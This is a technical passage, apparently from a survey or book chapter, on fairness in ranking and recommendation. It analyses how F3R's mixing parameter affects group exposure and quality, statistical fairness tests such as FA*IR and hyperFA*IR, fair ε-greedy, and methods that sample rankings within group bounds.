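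Other researchers soon used the generator to define a fair list. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) used it to calibrate a statistical test that rejects a ranking if the protected group has far fewer places near the top than random draws would normally give it. If B's target were one half, a four-slot page with nothing from B would fail at a 10% significance level, before any correction for testing several depths. Pure group sampling produces such a page one time in 16, so a system that follows the rule exactly will sometimes fail the test on a single page.

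*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) presents the generator as a way to make an existing ranking fairer, which is much closer to F3R's purpose. Rio and colleagues cite that overview but not the 2016 paper, so the generator may have influenced F3R indirectly.

Cachel and Rundensteiner (2023) extended the generator to any number of groups in *FairRankTune*. They also noted that the same value of f can produce a fair list or an unfair one, depending on the size of the protected group. Their version starts from each group's proportion of the items and uses a separate setting to move away from that proportion. Once any group runs out, it adds the remaining items one whole group at a time, from the smallest group to the largest. That may be acceptable in test data, but on a live page it would leave the largest group with the worst positions.

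## Setting the mixing probability

With pure group sampling, each group's expected share equals its target. When the system fills some slots greedily, the expected share also depends on how often the greedy rule picks that group.

### The expected share of a group

For each slot, the system uses group sampling with probability 1 − ε, and group sampling gives the slot to group k with probability ρ. Otherwise it uses the greedy rule. If q is the chance that the greedy choice comes from group k, the group's expected share is

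E = (1 − ε)ρ + εq

Suppose niche films have a target of 10% and supply 3% of the greedy choices. With ε at 0.2, their expected share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%. If q differs from slot to slot, the formula uses its average. As with pure group sampling, the result holds only if the drawn group always has a valid item.

Since q cannot be negative, a group's expected share never falls below (1 − ε)ρ. A tolerance of τ requires a share of at least (1 − τ)ρ, so an operator who sets ε equal to τ keeps every group within tolerance on average. This is why Rio and colleagues can use one number for both. The floor doesn't depend on the relevance scores, because even a recommender that underrates a group can't push q below zero. The floor also applies to each slot separately, so it covers position-weighted exposure, provided the site shows items in the order the system picked them.

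Since q is at most 1, a group's expected share is at most (1 − ε)ρ + ε, which is also the upper limit for a tolerance of ε.

Both limits apply to the average over the random draws. If q is 0 and ε equals τ, the expected share is exactly at the edge of the tolerance, and the realised share would fall below it by chance in roughly half of all long sessions. In the experiments of Rio and colleagues, F3R generally met the tolerance, probably because the greedy rule gave most groups at least some slots. Groups fell short only at values of ε close to 0, where the tolerance leaves almost no room for lost slots.

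### How large the shortfall really is

Subtracting the expected share from the target gives the shortfall:

ρ − E = ε(ρ − q)

As a fraction of the target, the shortfall is ε(1 − q/ρ). If greedy selection never chooses the group, the shortfall is ε. If it gives the group half its target, the shortfall is ε/2, and if it gives the group its whole target, there is no shortfall for any value of ε.

Setting ε equal to τ can therefore be much too cautious. The largest value that keeps a group within tolerance on average is

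ε = τ ÷ (1 − q/ρ)

With a tolerance of 10%, ε can be 0.5 instead of 0.1 if the greedy rule gives a group 80% of its target. If the greedy rule leaves every group within tolerance, ε can be 1 and the system needs no group sampling.

### The running example

In the running example, the greedy choice always comes from A, so q is 0 for B in every slot. The number of B items on a page still follows a binomial distribution with four trials, but the probability of B in each trial is now (1 − ε)/2.

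| ε | B's expected share | Pages with nothing from B | Expected quality | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 3.43 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 13% | 3.48 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 32% | 3.55 | 97% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 3.65 | 100% |

As ε increases, B's share falls linearly, but quality rises fastest at the start. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 reduces B's exposure by a fifth and recovers about a quarter of the quality lost to group sampling. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes another half of B's original exposure and recovers 43% of the lost quality. Quality rises faster at first because the early gain comes mostly from pages with three or four B items, which lose the most quality. These make up 31% of pages when ε is 0 and 18% when it is 0.2.

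If the finished page is sorted by score, the floor no longer holds for weighted exposure, just as equality no longer held under pure group sampling. With ε at 0.2 and logarithmic weights, B's weighted share after sorting is about 30%, below the floor of 40%.

### Why the chance of a greedy choice changes

The value of q depends on ε, because ε affects the earlier picks, and each pick removes an item, which changes what the greedy rule would choose next. A value measured from lists that the greedy rule built alone may therefore not hold when the two rules are mixed.

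For example, a list has 12 slots, as the larger bundles in F3R's experiments do. Group B has a target share of one half, and its items rank second, sixth, tenth and so on by score. The greedy rule gives B 3 slots, or 25%. With a tolerance of 10%, the formula then gives a suggested ε of 0.2 and a predicted share of 45% for B, which is the lowest share the tolerance allows.

In fact, q falls to about 14% at that setting, and B's expected share is 42.7%, a shortfall of about 15%. Group sampling places more B items than the greedy rule would, which uses up B's best items. Later greedy slots then tend to go to A until A has caught up, partly undoing the effect of the sampled slots. In a very long list with the same pattern, q would approach 0 and B's share would approach its minimum of 40%.

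Short lists can behave the other way. Suppose B's best item in the running example scored 0.97 instead of 0.80. The greedy rule alone would put it first and fill the other three slots from A, so q would again be 25%. As ε approaches 0, q rises to 47%, because the 0.97 item remains the greedy choice until the system draws from B. At an ε of 0.2, B's expected share is 48%, whereas a fixed q of 25% would give 45%.

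In a bundle, one sampled item can raise the chance that the next greedy choice comes from the same group. For example, a niche film from the 1970s makes other films from that period more compatible with the bundle. A type limit can lower that chance by removing the group's best remaining items. The floor of (1 − ε)ρ still holds in both cases, as long as no group runs out of items. Any plan that relies on more than the floor needs a value of q measured at the setting in use.

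### One coin per slot or one per list

F3R chooses between the two rules separately for each slot. The system could instead choose once for the whole list, using the greedy rule for every slot with probability ε and group sampling for every slot otherwise. In the running example, both methods give B the same expected share, which is 25% when ε is 0.5, but the pages they produce look quite different.

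| Items from B on the page | One coin per slot | One coin per page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Expected quality | 3.55 | 3.54 |

Flipping a coin for each slot most often produces a page with one item from B, consistent with a 25% share. When one coin decides the whole page, more than half of users see no items from B, and nearly one in six sees three or four. A returning visitor might find the page completely changed. Quality is also slightly lower, because uneven pages lose more of it than they gain.

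The number of B items per page has twice the variance with a single coin as with a toss for each slot, so a session needs about twice as many pages for the share of B items to get equally close to its expected value. This is a good reason to toss for each slot when the producer is small or the session is short.

Flipping one coin per list makes the results easier to predict, though. Every pick in a greedy list is then greedy, so q doesn't depend on ε and the operator can read it directly from greedy logs. Expected share and expected quality both change linearly with ε, so the operator can measure each pure rule once and calculate the result for any mix. In a bundle, the greedy rule also never has to work around a sampled item, although sampled bundles get no greedy picks to improve them.

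In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims randomly choose between two rules for ordering the whole list. With probability φ, the system samples a merit for each item from its estimated distribution of that item's merit, then sorts by the samples. Otherwise, it sorts by expected merit. They prove that this mixture is φ-fair, which means that an item's chance of appearing in the top k places is at least φ times the chance that it truly belongs there. If an applicant has a 40% chance of being among the three best and φ is 0.9, the applicant appears in the top three at least 36% of the time. This lower bound has the same form as (1 − ε)ρ, with φ in place of 1 − ε and the item's chance of belonging in the top k in place of the operator's chosen target. They also show that a mixture is usually not the best rule at its level of fairness.

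### A procedure for choosing the value

An operator who tosses for each slot can set ε as follows.

1. Estimate q for each group. If the site already uses the greedy rule, this is the group's share of the slots in recent lists. If not, rerun recent requests through the greedy rule without showing anyone the results.
2. Choose the tolerance τ.
3. For each group with q below its target, calculate τ ÷ (1 − q/ρ). Take the smallest result, or 1 if that is lower.
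4. Test this value on past requests or a small part of the traffic. At every slot, record which group the greedy rule would have chosen from, even when group sampling fills the slot.
5. Calculate ε again with the new values of q, and repeat the test until the expected shares are within tolerance. Then lower ε a little to leave room for chance.

The record in step 4 gives q at the current setting, which cannot be obtained from the greedy logs. Making this record requires one extra search through the candidates for each sampled slot.

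Suppose a film site has a tolerance of 10% and finds these shares in its greedy lists.

| Films | Target | Share under the greedy rule | Largest ε within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 60% | 75% | no limit |
| Middling | 30% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Niche | 10% | 3% | 0.14 |

The niche films set the limit on ε, so the operator tries 0.14. If the test shows that q for these films has dropped to 1%, their expected share is 8.7%, below the 9% that the tolerance requires. The recalculated ε is then 0.11, barely above the 0.10 that the operator could have chosen without measuring q. Estimating q is mainly useful when the greedy rule still gives the group furthest below its target a large part of that target.

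Relying on q also means that the tolerance may not hold in every type of search. With ε at 0.14, niche films could be within tolerance overall but 14% short in searches where the greedy rule never picks them. If ε equals τ, the expected share is within tolerance in every type of search. An operator with a legal duty towards a group may prefer that simpler guarantee. Anyone who uses a higher ε should measure q again whenever the recommender or the catalogue changes.

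### Minimum probabilities in bandit algorithms

The same formula appears in older work on bandit problems, in which an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns how good they are from the results. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of gambling machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payouts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave an algorithm called Exp3, which chooses among K options with probabilities

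p = (1 − γ) × (the option's weight ÷ the total weight) + γ/K

An option's weight grows with the rewards it has produced. The last term keeps every option's probability at or above γ/K, however low its rewards. This bound is the same as F3R's floor when the targets all equal 1/K and γ replaces 1 − ε.

Auer and colleagues had a different purpose, however. They wanted the algorithm to keep trying every option, because one that gave low rewards at first might give higher ones later. A probability floor for learning can be tiny. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their recommended setting for four options and 10,000 choices makes γ about 0.018, so each option keeps a probability of at least 0.45%. The recommended γ shrinks as the number of choices grows. A fairness floor must stay fixed, and with four equal targets and a tolerance of 10%, it would be 22.5%, so an operator cannot assume that a system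 is fair because it explores.

*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) applies such limits to groups of content. Its algorithms keep each group's probability between a lower and an upper bound at every step and for every kind of user. In one example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75% of what a reader gets, so each side keeps at least 25%. The upper bound limits the excess that F3R permits, but it requires solving at least one small optimisation problem per choice.

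*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm most similar to F3R, designed for robots that share out work among people. To give each of K people at least a probability v of being picked, the algorithm picks the person who currently looks best with probability 1 − Kv and otherwise picks anyone at random. This is F3R's rule with equal targets and ε = 1 − Kv. For example, with four people and a minimum of 10%, ε is 0.6.

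Claure and colleagues also tested whether such minimums matter to the people involved. Pairs of online participants played a shared game of Tetris in which an algorithm decided whose turn it was, guaranteeing each player at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. The weaker players trusted the system significantly more at 33% than at 25%, and the teams' scores did not fall as the minimum rose. To reduce random variation in games of only 30 turns, the researchers used a version of the algorithm that scheduled turns instead of drawing them at random. The result therefore supports guaranteeing a minimum but is weak evidence of how people would react to a lottery.

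Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, guarantee after every round the number of times each option has actually been chosen, which a minimum probability cannot do.

Each option's minimum probability can also apply on average across contexts, such as types of task or user, instead of in each one, as in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's simulations with two options, each best in one of two equally common contexts, the minimum did not reduce performance, because choosing the best option every time already satisfied it. When one context came up only 10% of the time and one option was best only there, performance began to fall once the minimum exceeded 10%.

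F3R applies its floor to every user, which can be wasteful. Suppose half of a site's users prefer group A and half prefer group B, and each group has a target of one half. The greedy rule already meets both targets exactly. An operator who set ε to 0.1 without measuring q would fill 90% of slots by group sampling. Half of those, or 45% of all slots, would go to the group the user likes less, without increasing either group's overall exposure.

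### Parameters that are easy to confuse

In most bandit work, ε is the probability of choosing at random, and the algorithm takes the best option the rest of the time. F3R reverses this, so ε is the probability of taking the best item. A programmer who follows the usual convention and sets ε to 0.1 would build a system that is greedy 90% of the time instead of 10%, and B's expected share in the running example would be 5% instead of 45%.

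In *Toward creating a fairer ranking in search engine results*, Gao and Shah use ε in its usual sense, as the probability of a random choice. Otherwise, their fair ε-greedy rule picks from a group that is behind its quota. Other papers use different letters for closely related probabilities.

| Parameter | Source | Meaning | Fairest value | Effect of setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε in F3R | Rio and colleagues | Chance of taking the best item overall | 0 | Pure greedy rule |
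| ε in fair ε-greedy | Gao and Shah | Chance of picking a group at random, with equal probabilities | 0 | A random group every time |
| f | Yang and Stoyanovich | Chance that the next place goes to the protected group | The group's target share | The whole protected group comes first |
| φ | *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* | Chance of using the fair rule for the whole list | 1 | The fair rule every time |

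Both versions of ε are fairest at 0, but for different reasons. At ε = 0, F3R draws every group at random, whereas fair ε-greedy follows its quotas and uses no randomness. With two groups and equal targets, F3R at ε = 0 chooses groups the same way as fair ε-greedy at ε = 1.

The parameter f is a target share, not a balance between fairness and quality. Two surveys, *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* and *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), call it p. The second describes it as a "fairness probability", which could suggest that higher values are always fairer. An operator should check what the system does when the parameter is 0 and when it is 1 before copying a published setting.

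## Checking and steadying the exposure groups receive

The expected shares calculated so far are averages over many random draws, but a user sees one page and a producer sees one month of sales. The gap between the actual and expected shares depends mainly on how many slots that page or month contains.

### How far shares stray by chance

With pure group sampling, the system makes an independent draw for each slot. Over N slots, the standard deviation of a group's realised share, which measures its typical distance from the target ρ, is

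√(ρ(1 − ρ)/N)

For a target of one half and a session of 300 slots, the standard deviation of a group's share is 2.9 percentage points. With two equal groups, F, the score of the worst-served group, averages about 0.95 over such sessions, even with ε at 0. About 7% of sessions score below 0.90, which is outside a 10% tolerance. An F of 0.95 in a short log is therefore no reason to suspect the software.

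Small groups have a harder time, because the same number of lost slots is a larger fraction of a small target.

| Target | Standard deviation over 300 slots | As a fraction of the target | Slots needed to be within a 10% tolerance in 95% of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 points | 6% | 270 |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 10% | 810 |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 17% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 57% | 27,000 |

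A group with a target of 10% misses the tolerance by chance in about a quarter of 300-slot sessions, even when the rule works correctly. Greedy slots make this worse by using up part of the tolerance. If ε is 0.05 and the greedy rule never picks the group, its expected share is 9.5%, halfway to the limit of 9%. Halving the margin left for chance variation roughly quadruples the number of slots a session needs to meet the tolerance reliably, from 2,400 to about 9,300.

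Position weights also add variation, because the top slot counts for more than the others and only one group can have it. With logarithmic weights, a four-slot page varies as much as a page with 3.6 equally weighted slots, so a session needs about 12% more pages to be as steady as it would be with equal weights. With weights of 1/j, it needs about 31% more.

When ε is above 0, the expected share E replaces ρ in the formula. The substitution is exact in the running example, where the greedy choice always comes from A. In a longer list with closer scores, greedy picks partly offset the sampled ones, so the shares vary somewhat less than the formula gives.

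A single page has so few slots that a group can get none by chance. In the running example, this happens to B on 6.25% of pages when ε is 0 and on about 32% when ε is 0.5.

### When an average is enough

For a shop, such pages may not matter, because later pages even out the earlier ones. Over 100,000 slots, the share going to a group with a 10% target has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

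A hiring shortlist is different. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tosses a coin for each recruiter to choose one of two groups, then shows that group's ten best candidates. Each group gets five places on average, but no recruiter ever sees a list with five from each. F3R is less extreme because it draws a group separately for each slot, but with ten slots and equal targets, about 11% of its lists would still split eight to two or worse.

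Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* that the law may require every list to be fair to groups in high-stakes settings such as online recruiting. They say a rule that is fair only on average typically misses its target by about √k places in a list of k, which they consider impractical when k is about 10. For two equal groups, the standard deviation of each group's number of places under group sampling is half of that, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

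There are also good arguments for letting the lists vary. In *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, Gorantla and colleagues imagine several companies using one recruitment system to rank the same candidates for similar jobs. If the system always returns the same list, every company sees the same people at the top. Even if the list includes enough women, biased scores may put them in the lower places for every company. Random lists give other candidates a turn at the top. A guarantee for every list can also be impossible to match to a small target. On a four-slot page, guaranteeing one slot to a group with a 10% target would give it 25% of the slots.

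These arguments are partly compatible, because a system can choose at random among rankings that all contain enough items from each group. It is harder to settle whether chance belongs in a decision that a person faces only once. Gorantla and colleagues favour random rankings in general but warn that they can be "risky and opaque" in high-risk, one-time uses. A rejected applicant might reasonably object to losing a place to a lottery. But a score gap of 0.01 between two applicants may be little more than noise, in which case a fixed order is just as arbitrary and always favours the same person.

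Measuring each group's average exposure over a suitable period is enough for a shop with heavy traffic. An employer making a single shortlist is safer setting limits on the number of candidates from each group, and should be able to explain any random draw that decides who gets in.

### Testing a list for unfairness

An auditor needs a way to tell bad luck from a biased system. The FA\*IR test treats group sampling as the model of a fair list. For each depth i, Zehlike and colleagues count the protected group's places among the first i, then calculate the probability that i random draws, each picking the protected group with probability p, would give it that many or fewer. The list fails if this probability is at or below a significance level α at any depth. With p at one half and α at 10%, a list needs at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven, three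 in the first nine and four in the first twelve.

One of their examples comes from XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search for economists returned a woman in first place, followed by nine men. Suppose women should have at least 40% of the places. After eight places, the chance of drawing at most one woman is

0.6⁸ + 8 × 0.4 × 0.6⁷ = 10.6%

so the list still passes at the 10% level. After nine places, the chance is 7.1%, and the list fails.

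Testing a fair list at several depths makes it more likely to fail at least once. The effect is small here, where a list built by random draws with p at 40% fails somewhere in its first ten places 11.1% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. Lowering the threshold at each depth to 7.5% reduces the overall rate to 8.7%, and the economist list still fails. Long lists need a much larger correction. With p at one half and 1,000 places, Zehlike and colleagues lower the threshold at each depth to 0.96% to keep the overall rate at 10%.

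A correct system sometimes fails the test, so a failure does not prove bias, and a pass on a short list is even weaker evidence of fairness. Suppose B should get half the slots but the system gives it only 40%. A test of one four-slot page detects this only when the page has nothing from B, which happens 13% of the time. A single test of 300 pooled slots detects it about 98% of the time.

In a very large log, a group can fail the test even when its shortfall is within the tolerance. Over 100,000 slots, for example, a group with a target ρ of 50% fails if it receives 49.7%, although a tolerance τ of 10% allows any share down to 45%. The auditor can avoid this by setting p to the lowest share allowed, ρ(1 − τ).

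### When the pool is small

The FA\*IR test assumes that the chance of drawing a protected candidate stays the same regardless of how many are already in the list. When the list takes a large part of a small pool, this assumption allows too much variation in the number of protected candidates. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the list with a random shuffle of the actual candidates. The number of protected candidates in the first k places then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

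Suppose 50 people apply for a job, 20 of them women, and the employer shortlists 30. Women are 40% of the applicants, so a fair process would shortlist 12 women on average, but this shortlist includes only 9.

| Model | Chance of nine women or fewer | Result at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, as in FA\*IR | 17.6% | Passes |
| Hypergeometric, as in hyperFA\*IR | 7.1% | Fails |

The hypergeometric result is the right one for this question. With nine women on the shortlist, 11 of the 20 rejected applicants (55%) are women, and the binomial model doesn't account for how small the rejected group is. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues report that the two models begin to diverge once the list includes more than about 10% of the pool. They recommend the binomial model for the first ten results of a web search, where the pool is enormous.

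A simulation corrects for testing at many depths. It shuffles the candidates many times, records the smallest chance found at any depth in each shuffle, and sets the threshold so that only a fraction α of the shuffles fail. About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate these probabilities to within 0.001.

The hypergeometric and binomial models were both tried on students at an elite university, ranked by grades. In one cohort of 56, students from poorer backgrounds made up 58% of the group but were under-represented in most of the ranking below the very top, and both tests rejected the ranking. In another cohort, women were over-represented, and all of them appeared in roughly the first 70% of the ranking, with only men below. The hypergeometric test rejected this ranking, with a score of 1.68%, while the binomial test accepted it.

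An auditor of F3R may need both models, because they test different things. The rule keeps the same draw probabilities throughout a list, so when ε is 0, the binomial model correctly describes software that follows the rule, until a group runs out. The hypergeometric model shows whether a list favours some members of a particular pool over others. If the target is deliberately higher than the group's share of the pool, a correct system could fail the hypergeometric test for over-representation.

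For such cases, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues give each protected candidate a weight of

ω = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

where p is now the group's share of the pool. With a target of 50% and a share of 30%, the weight is 2.33. The first draw then picks the protected group half the time, but its probability tends to fall as the group is used up, so the complete ranking ends with the pool's own proportions.

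### Repairing a list that fails

Zehlike and colleagues also use their test to build lists. Their algorithm fills each place with the best remaining candidate, unless that would leave the protected group below the test's minimum. In that case, it takes the best remaining protected candidate.

In the running example, with B as the protected group and a 10% significance level, the test requires one item from B by the fourth slot. The algorithm therefore always returns three items from A followed by B's best. Quality is 3.57, or 98% of the greedy maximum. Every page includes an item from B, but B gets only 25% of the slots, half its target, and its other three items never appear. A statistical test can require only a small share in a list this short. The minimum share gets closer to the target in longer lists, reaching about 46% over 1,000 places with the corrected threshold. The algorithm suits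 an operator who must avoid extreme lists, but not one who has promised a group half the exposure.

### A running quota with some random draws

Chance variation also shrinks if the system counts each group's results as it fills the list and favours a group that has fallen behind. Gao and Shah do this in their fair ε-greedy rule, where ε is the probability of choosing a group at random. For two groups and a list of k results, the rule works as follows.

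1. Put the search engine's top result in the list.
2. For the next place, choose one of the two groups with equal probability, with a total chance of ε.
3. Otherwise, compare the first group's count with its quota so far, which is its final quota times the fraction of the list already filled. If the count is lower, choose the first group. If not, choose the second.
4. Add the best remaining result from the chosen group.
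5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list has k results, then sort it in the search engine's original order.

In the running example, with ε at 0 and equal quotas, the rule places A's best item first, then two items from B, then another from A. Every page has two items from each group and a quality of 3.45, slightly above the average of 3.43 under pure group sampling.

The quota also limits the effect of random draws. A page can leave out B only if all three draws after the first item are random and pick A. With Gao and Shah's ε at 0.5, this happens on 1.6% of pages. But the rule counts only within a single list, so it doesn't make up a shortfall on later pages. The comparison in the next section covers rules that do.

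Gao and Shah tested the rule on 100 popular Google searches from March and June 2019. They collected up to 100 results for each search and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two topics. For the search "hurricane lane update", one topic was the storm's severity and forecast, and the other was official and travel announcements. They also used 50 queries on *New York Times* articles from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and ranked the articles with BM25, a standard word-matching formula.

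They tried equal quotas and quotas proportional to each topic's share of the results. For equal quotas, the degree of bias is 0 if the first ten results are evenly split between topics and 1 if all ten come from one topic. An eight-to-two split scores 0.28. For proportional quotas, the degree of bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target shares, so the two scores are not comparable. They measured quality with α-nDCG, which rewards relevant results near the top but gives less credit for repeating a topic. For rules with random draws, they report averages over 1,000 runs.

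| Ranking | Google: bias | Google: α-nDCG | News: bias | News: α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.299 | 0.847 | 0.310 | 0.507 |
| Equal quotas, ε = 0 | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.000 | 0.581 |
| Equal quotas, ε = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.948 | 0.002 | 0.581 |
| Equal quotas, ε = 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.946 | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| Equal quotas, ε = 1 | 0.076 | 0.931 | 0.076 | 0.573 |
| Proportional quotas, ε = 0 | 0.002 | 0.896 | 0.003 | 0.559 |
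| Proportional quotas, ε = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.918 | 0.007 | 0.561 |
| Proportional quotas, ε = 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.931 | 0.042 | 0.567 |
| Proportional quotas, ε = 1 | 0.153 | 0.931 | 0.153 | 0.573 |

The news bias of 0.083 with equal quotas and ε at 0.5 is probably a misprint. Unless a topic runs out, the split depends only on the quotas and the random draws, so the two datasets should give nearly the same figure, as they do in the other rows with quotas.

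The row for equal quotas with ε at 1 shows the bias that chance alone produces, because every result after the fixed first one comes from group sampling with equal targets. Gao and Shah found a bias of 0.076, close to the average of 0.077 for ten fair coin tosses. Using the quota for every place after the first reduced the bias almost to zero and slightly raised α-nDCG. This is good evidence that a running quota steadies the shares.

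Gao and Shah also conclude that fairness can improve relevance, since every fair rule scored significantly higher than the original order. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the groups are topics and α-nDCG gives higher scores to lists with more varied topics. A balanced list therefore has an advantage that has little to do with how relevant each result is. This is clearest with the proportional quotas. On the Google data, α-nDCG rose from 0.896 to 0.931 as ε went from 0 to 1, while the lists moved further from their targets and closer to an even split. The scores seem to have risen because the mix of topics became more even, whether or not that was the target.

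Relevance also had little room to fall on the Google data, because about 80% of the documents were relevant. Ten results chosen at random, without regard to topic, scored 0.838, barely below the 0.847 of Google's own order. On the news data, random choice scored 0.525 and BM25 scored 0.507, even though fewer than 30% of the judged articles were relevant and the test should have been harder. Since random documents scored higher than a relevance ranking, the measure cannot show how much relevance is lost when a ranking is made fairer.

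Gao and Shah acknowledge that their work came close to studying diversity instead of fairness. Their example is a set of image results for "CEO" with five men followed by five women, which is diverse but not fair. Their rule can produce such a list because it ignores position when it counts results and sorts them at the end.

### Drawing only from acceptable lists

Gorantla and colleagues start from limits instead of quotas. The operator sets a lower and an upper bound on each group's number of places in the first k, and the system never produces a list outside them. The method uses the order of items within each group but does not compare items from different groups, because those comparisons may reflect bias. It rests on three axioms:

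- **In-group consistency:** items from the same group always appear in that group's own order.
- **Representation fairness:** every combination of counts within the bounds is equally likely, and no other combination ever occurs.
- **Ranking fairness:** the condition described earlier, under which two groups are equally likely to take neighbouring places in either order.

Only one way of drawing lists satisfies all three axioms. The system picks how many places each group gets at random from the allowed combinations, puts the groups' places in random order, and fills each place with the best remaining item from its group. In their proof, Gorantla and colleagues start with the last two places, which the third axiom makes interchangeable, and work upwards to show that all orders giving each group the same number of places must be equally likely.

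If each group in the running example must have between one and three slots, the system gives B one, two or three slots with equal probability. B still gets half the slots on average, and it now appears on every page. Expected quality is 3.44, about the same as under pure group sampling.

B also has a fair chance of each position. If a group has x of the k places and their order is random, it holds any given place with probability x/k. Its chance of holding any given place, including the top one, therefore lies between its lower and upper bounds, each divided by k. The same limits apply to its expected position-weighted share, provided nobody sorts the list afterwards.

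However, a group's average share can differ from its target. Suppose a group should have 10% of a ten-place list and the operator allows it between zero and three places. All four counts are equally likely, so the group averages 1.5 places, or 15%. With two groups, the operator can correct the average by centring the bounds on the target, here zero to two places, but a third of the lists then contain nothing from the group.

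The difficult step is choosing how many places each group gets. With many groups there can be too many combinations to list, and the system cannot draw the counts independently because they have to add up to k. Gorantla and colleagues give two algorithms. One counts the possibilities before drawing. Suppose three groups must each have one or two places in a list of four. If the last group takes one place, the others can share the remaining three in two ways, but if it takes two, there is only one way to share the rest. The algorithm therefore gives the last group one place with probability 2/3 and two places with probability 1/3, then draws the other groups' counts in the same way. This makes every valid combination exactly equally likely, and the running time grows with the number of groups times the square of the list's length.

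The other algorithm treats the allowed counts as points inside a geometric shape. It takes a random walk to a point in a slightly enlarged version of the shape, rounds that point to whole numbers, and tries again if the result breaks a bound. The sampling is only approximately uniform, but the algorithm was much faster for long lists in the experiments.

A simpler option for an operator who already runs F3R is to redraw any page that breaks the bounds. In the running example, with ε at 0 and bounds of one and three, this takes 1.14 attempts per page on average. With ε at 0.5, it takes about 1.5 attempts and raises B's expected share from 25% to 36%, because most of the rejected pages had nothing from B. Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues warn that with many groups and tight bounds, acceptable lists can be so rare that redrawing becomes impractical.

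### Why fair ε-greedy gave the smaller group too much

Gorantla and colleagues compared their method with fair ε-greedy on the credit scores of 1,000 German residents, where people under 25 made up 15% of the data but only 10% of the top 100 by score. They drew 1,000 lists of 100 places with each random method. Their method gave the younger group a steady chance of each place. Fair ε-greedy, with ε at 0.3, gave the group a larger share of places than its share of the data, and the group's chance of a place jumped at every fifth position, especially near the top.

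The jumps come from the quota, which Gorantla and colleagues set so that the older group should have 80% of the places. With ε at 0, the rule gives four places to the older group and one to the younger, then repeats. Further down the list, random draws blur this pattern.

The quota also explains much of the excess. Reserving 80% of places for the older group leaves 20% for the younger one, which is already more than its 15% target, so the comparison put Gao and Shah's rule at some disadvantage. But the rule also has a flaw, because its random draws give both groups equal chances whatever their targets. Those draws alone give each group at least ε/2 of the places on average. If ε/2 is above a group's target, the quota cannot correct the excess, so a group with a target of 15% gets too much whenever ε is above 0.3. Drawing the random group with probabilities equal to the targets, as F3R does,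 would remove this flaw.

Gorantla and colleagues' method never compares scores between groups, so it has no equivalent of F3R's greedy slots and cannot favour a group whose items happen to suit a particular user. Its bounds also apply only to the list as a whole, so a group with two places out of ten will have both in the bottom half 22% of the time. A version with separate bounds for successive parts of the list reduces this risk, but Gorantla and colleagues offer it as a heuristic and do not prove, as they do for the original method, that it is the only fair choice.

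### Protecting individual items as well

Group bounds do not change the within-group inequality described earlier. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* addresses this inequality by giving each item a minimum chance of appearing in each block of the list, such as a page, while every list still meets the group bounds.

Suppose every page in the running example must have two items from each group, and each item in B must appear on at least a quarter of pages. The best solution always shows A's two best items and B's best. The remaining slot goes to B's second item half the time and to its third and fourth a quarter of the time each. Expected quality is 3.435, only 0.4% below the 3.45 of a page that always shows B's top two. B's fourth item appears on 25% of pages, compared with 6% under pure group sampling.

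For larger problems, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues find the solution in four steps. They use linear programming to calculate how often each item should appear in each position. They add up each item's probabilities within each block, because it may be impossible to match the probabilities for exact positions using only lists that meet the group bounds. They then express the block probabilities as a random choice among acceptable assignments, each with its own probability. Finally, they draw one assignment and sort the items within each block by score.

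Ignoring the exact positions can reduce quality. With logarithmic position weights, the expected quality is provably at least 81% of the best possible for blocks of two and 64% for blocks of four. By the same formula, the guarantee falls to 45% for blocks of ten. These are worst cases, which arise when a few items are far better than the rest. In the experiments, the loss was at most 6% compared with the baseline methods. Those baselines did not meet both requirements on every run, so the 6% includes the quality lost by guaranteeing both.

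The method needs scores that are comparable across groups, a requirement the three-axiom method was designed to avoid. It also sorts each block by score, so an operator who measures position-weighted exposure would still find the lower-scoring group at the bottom of each page.

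## Choosing between group sampling and a fairness-weighted greedy rule

Neither F3R nor Gao and Shah's running quota compensates on later pages for a shortfall on earlier ones. Rio and colleagues also describe FairWG (fairness-weighted greedy), a rule that carries shortfalls forward from user to user. In their experiments, it generally gave better bundles than F3R at the same level of fairness.

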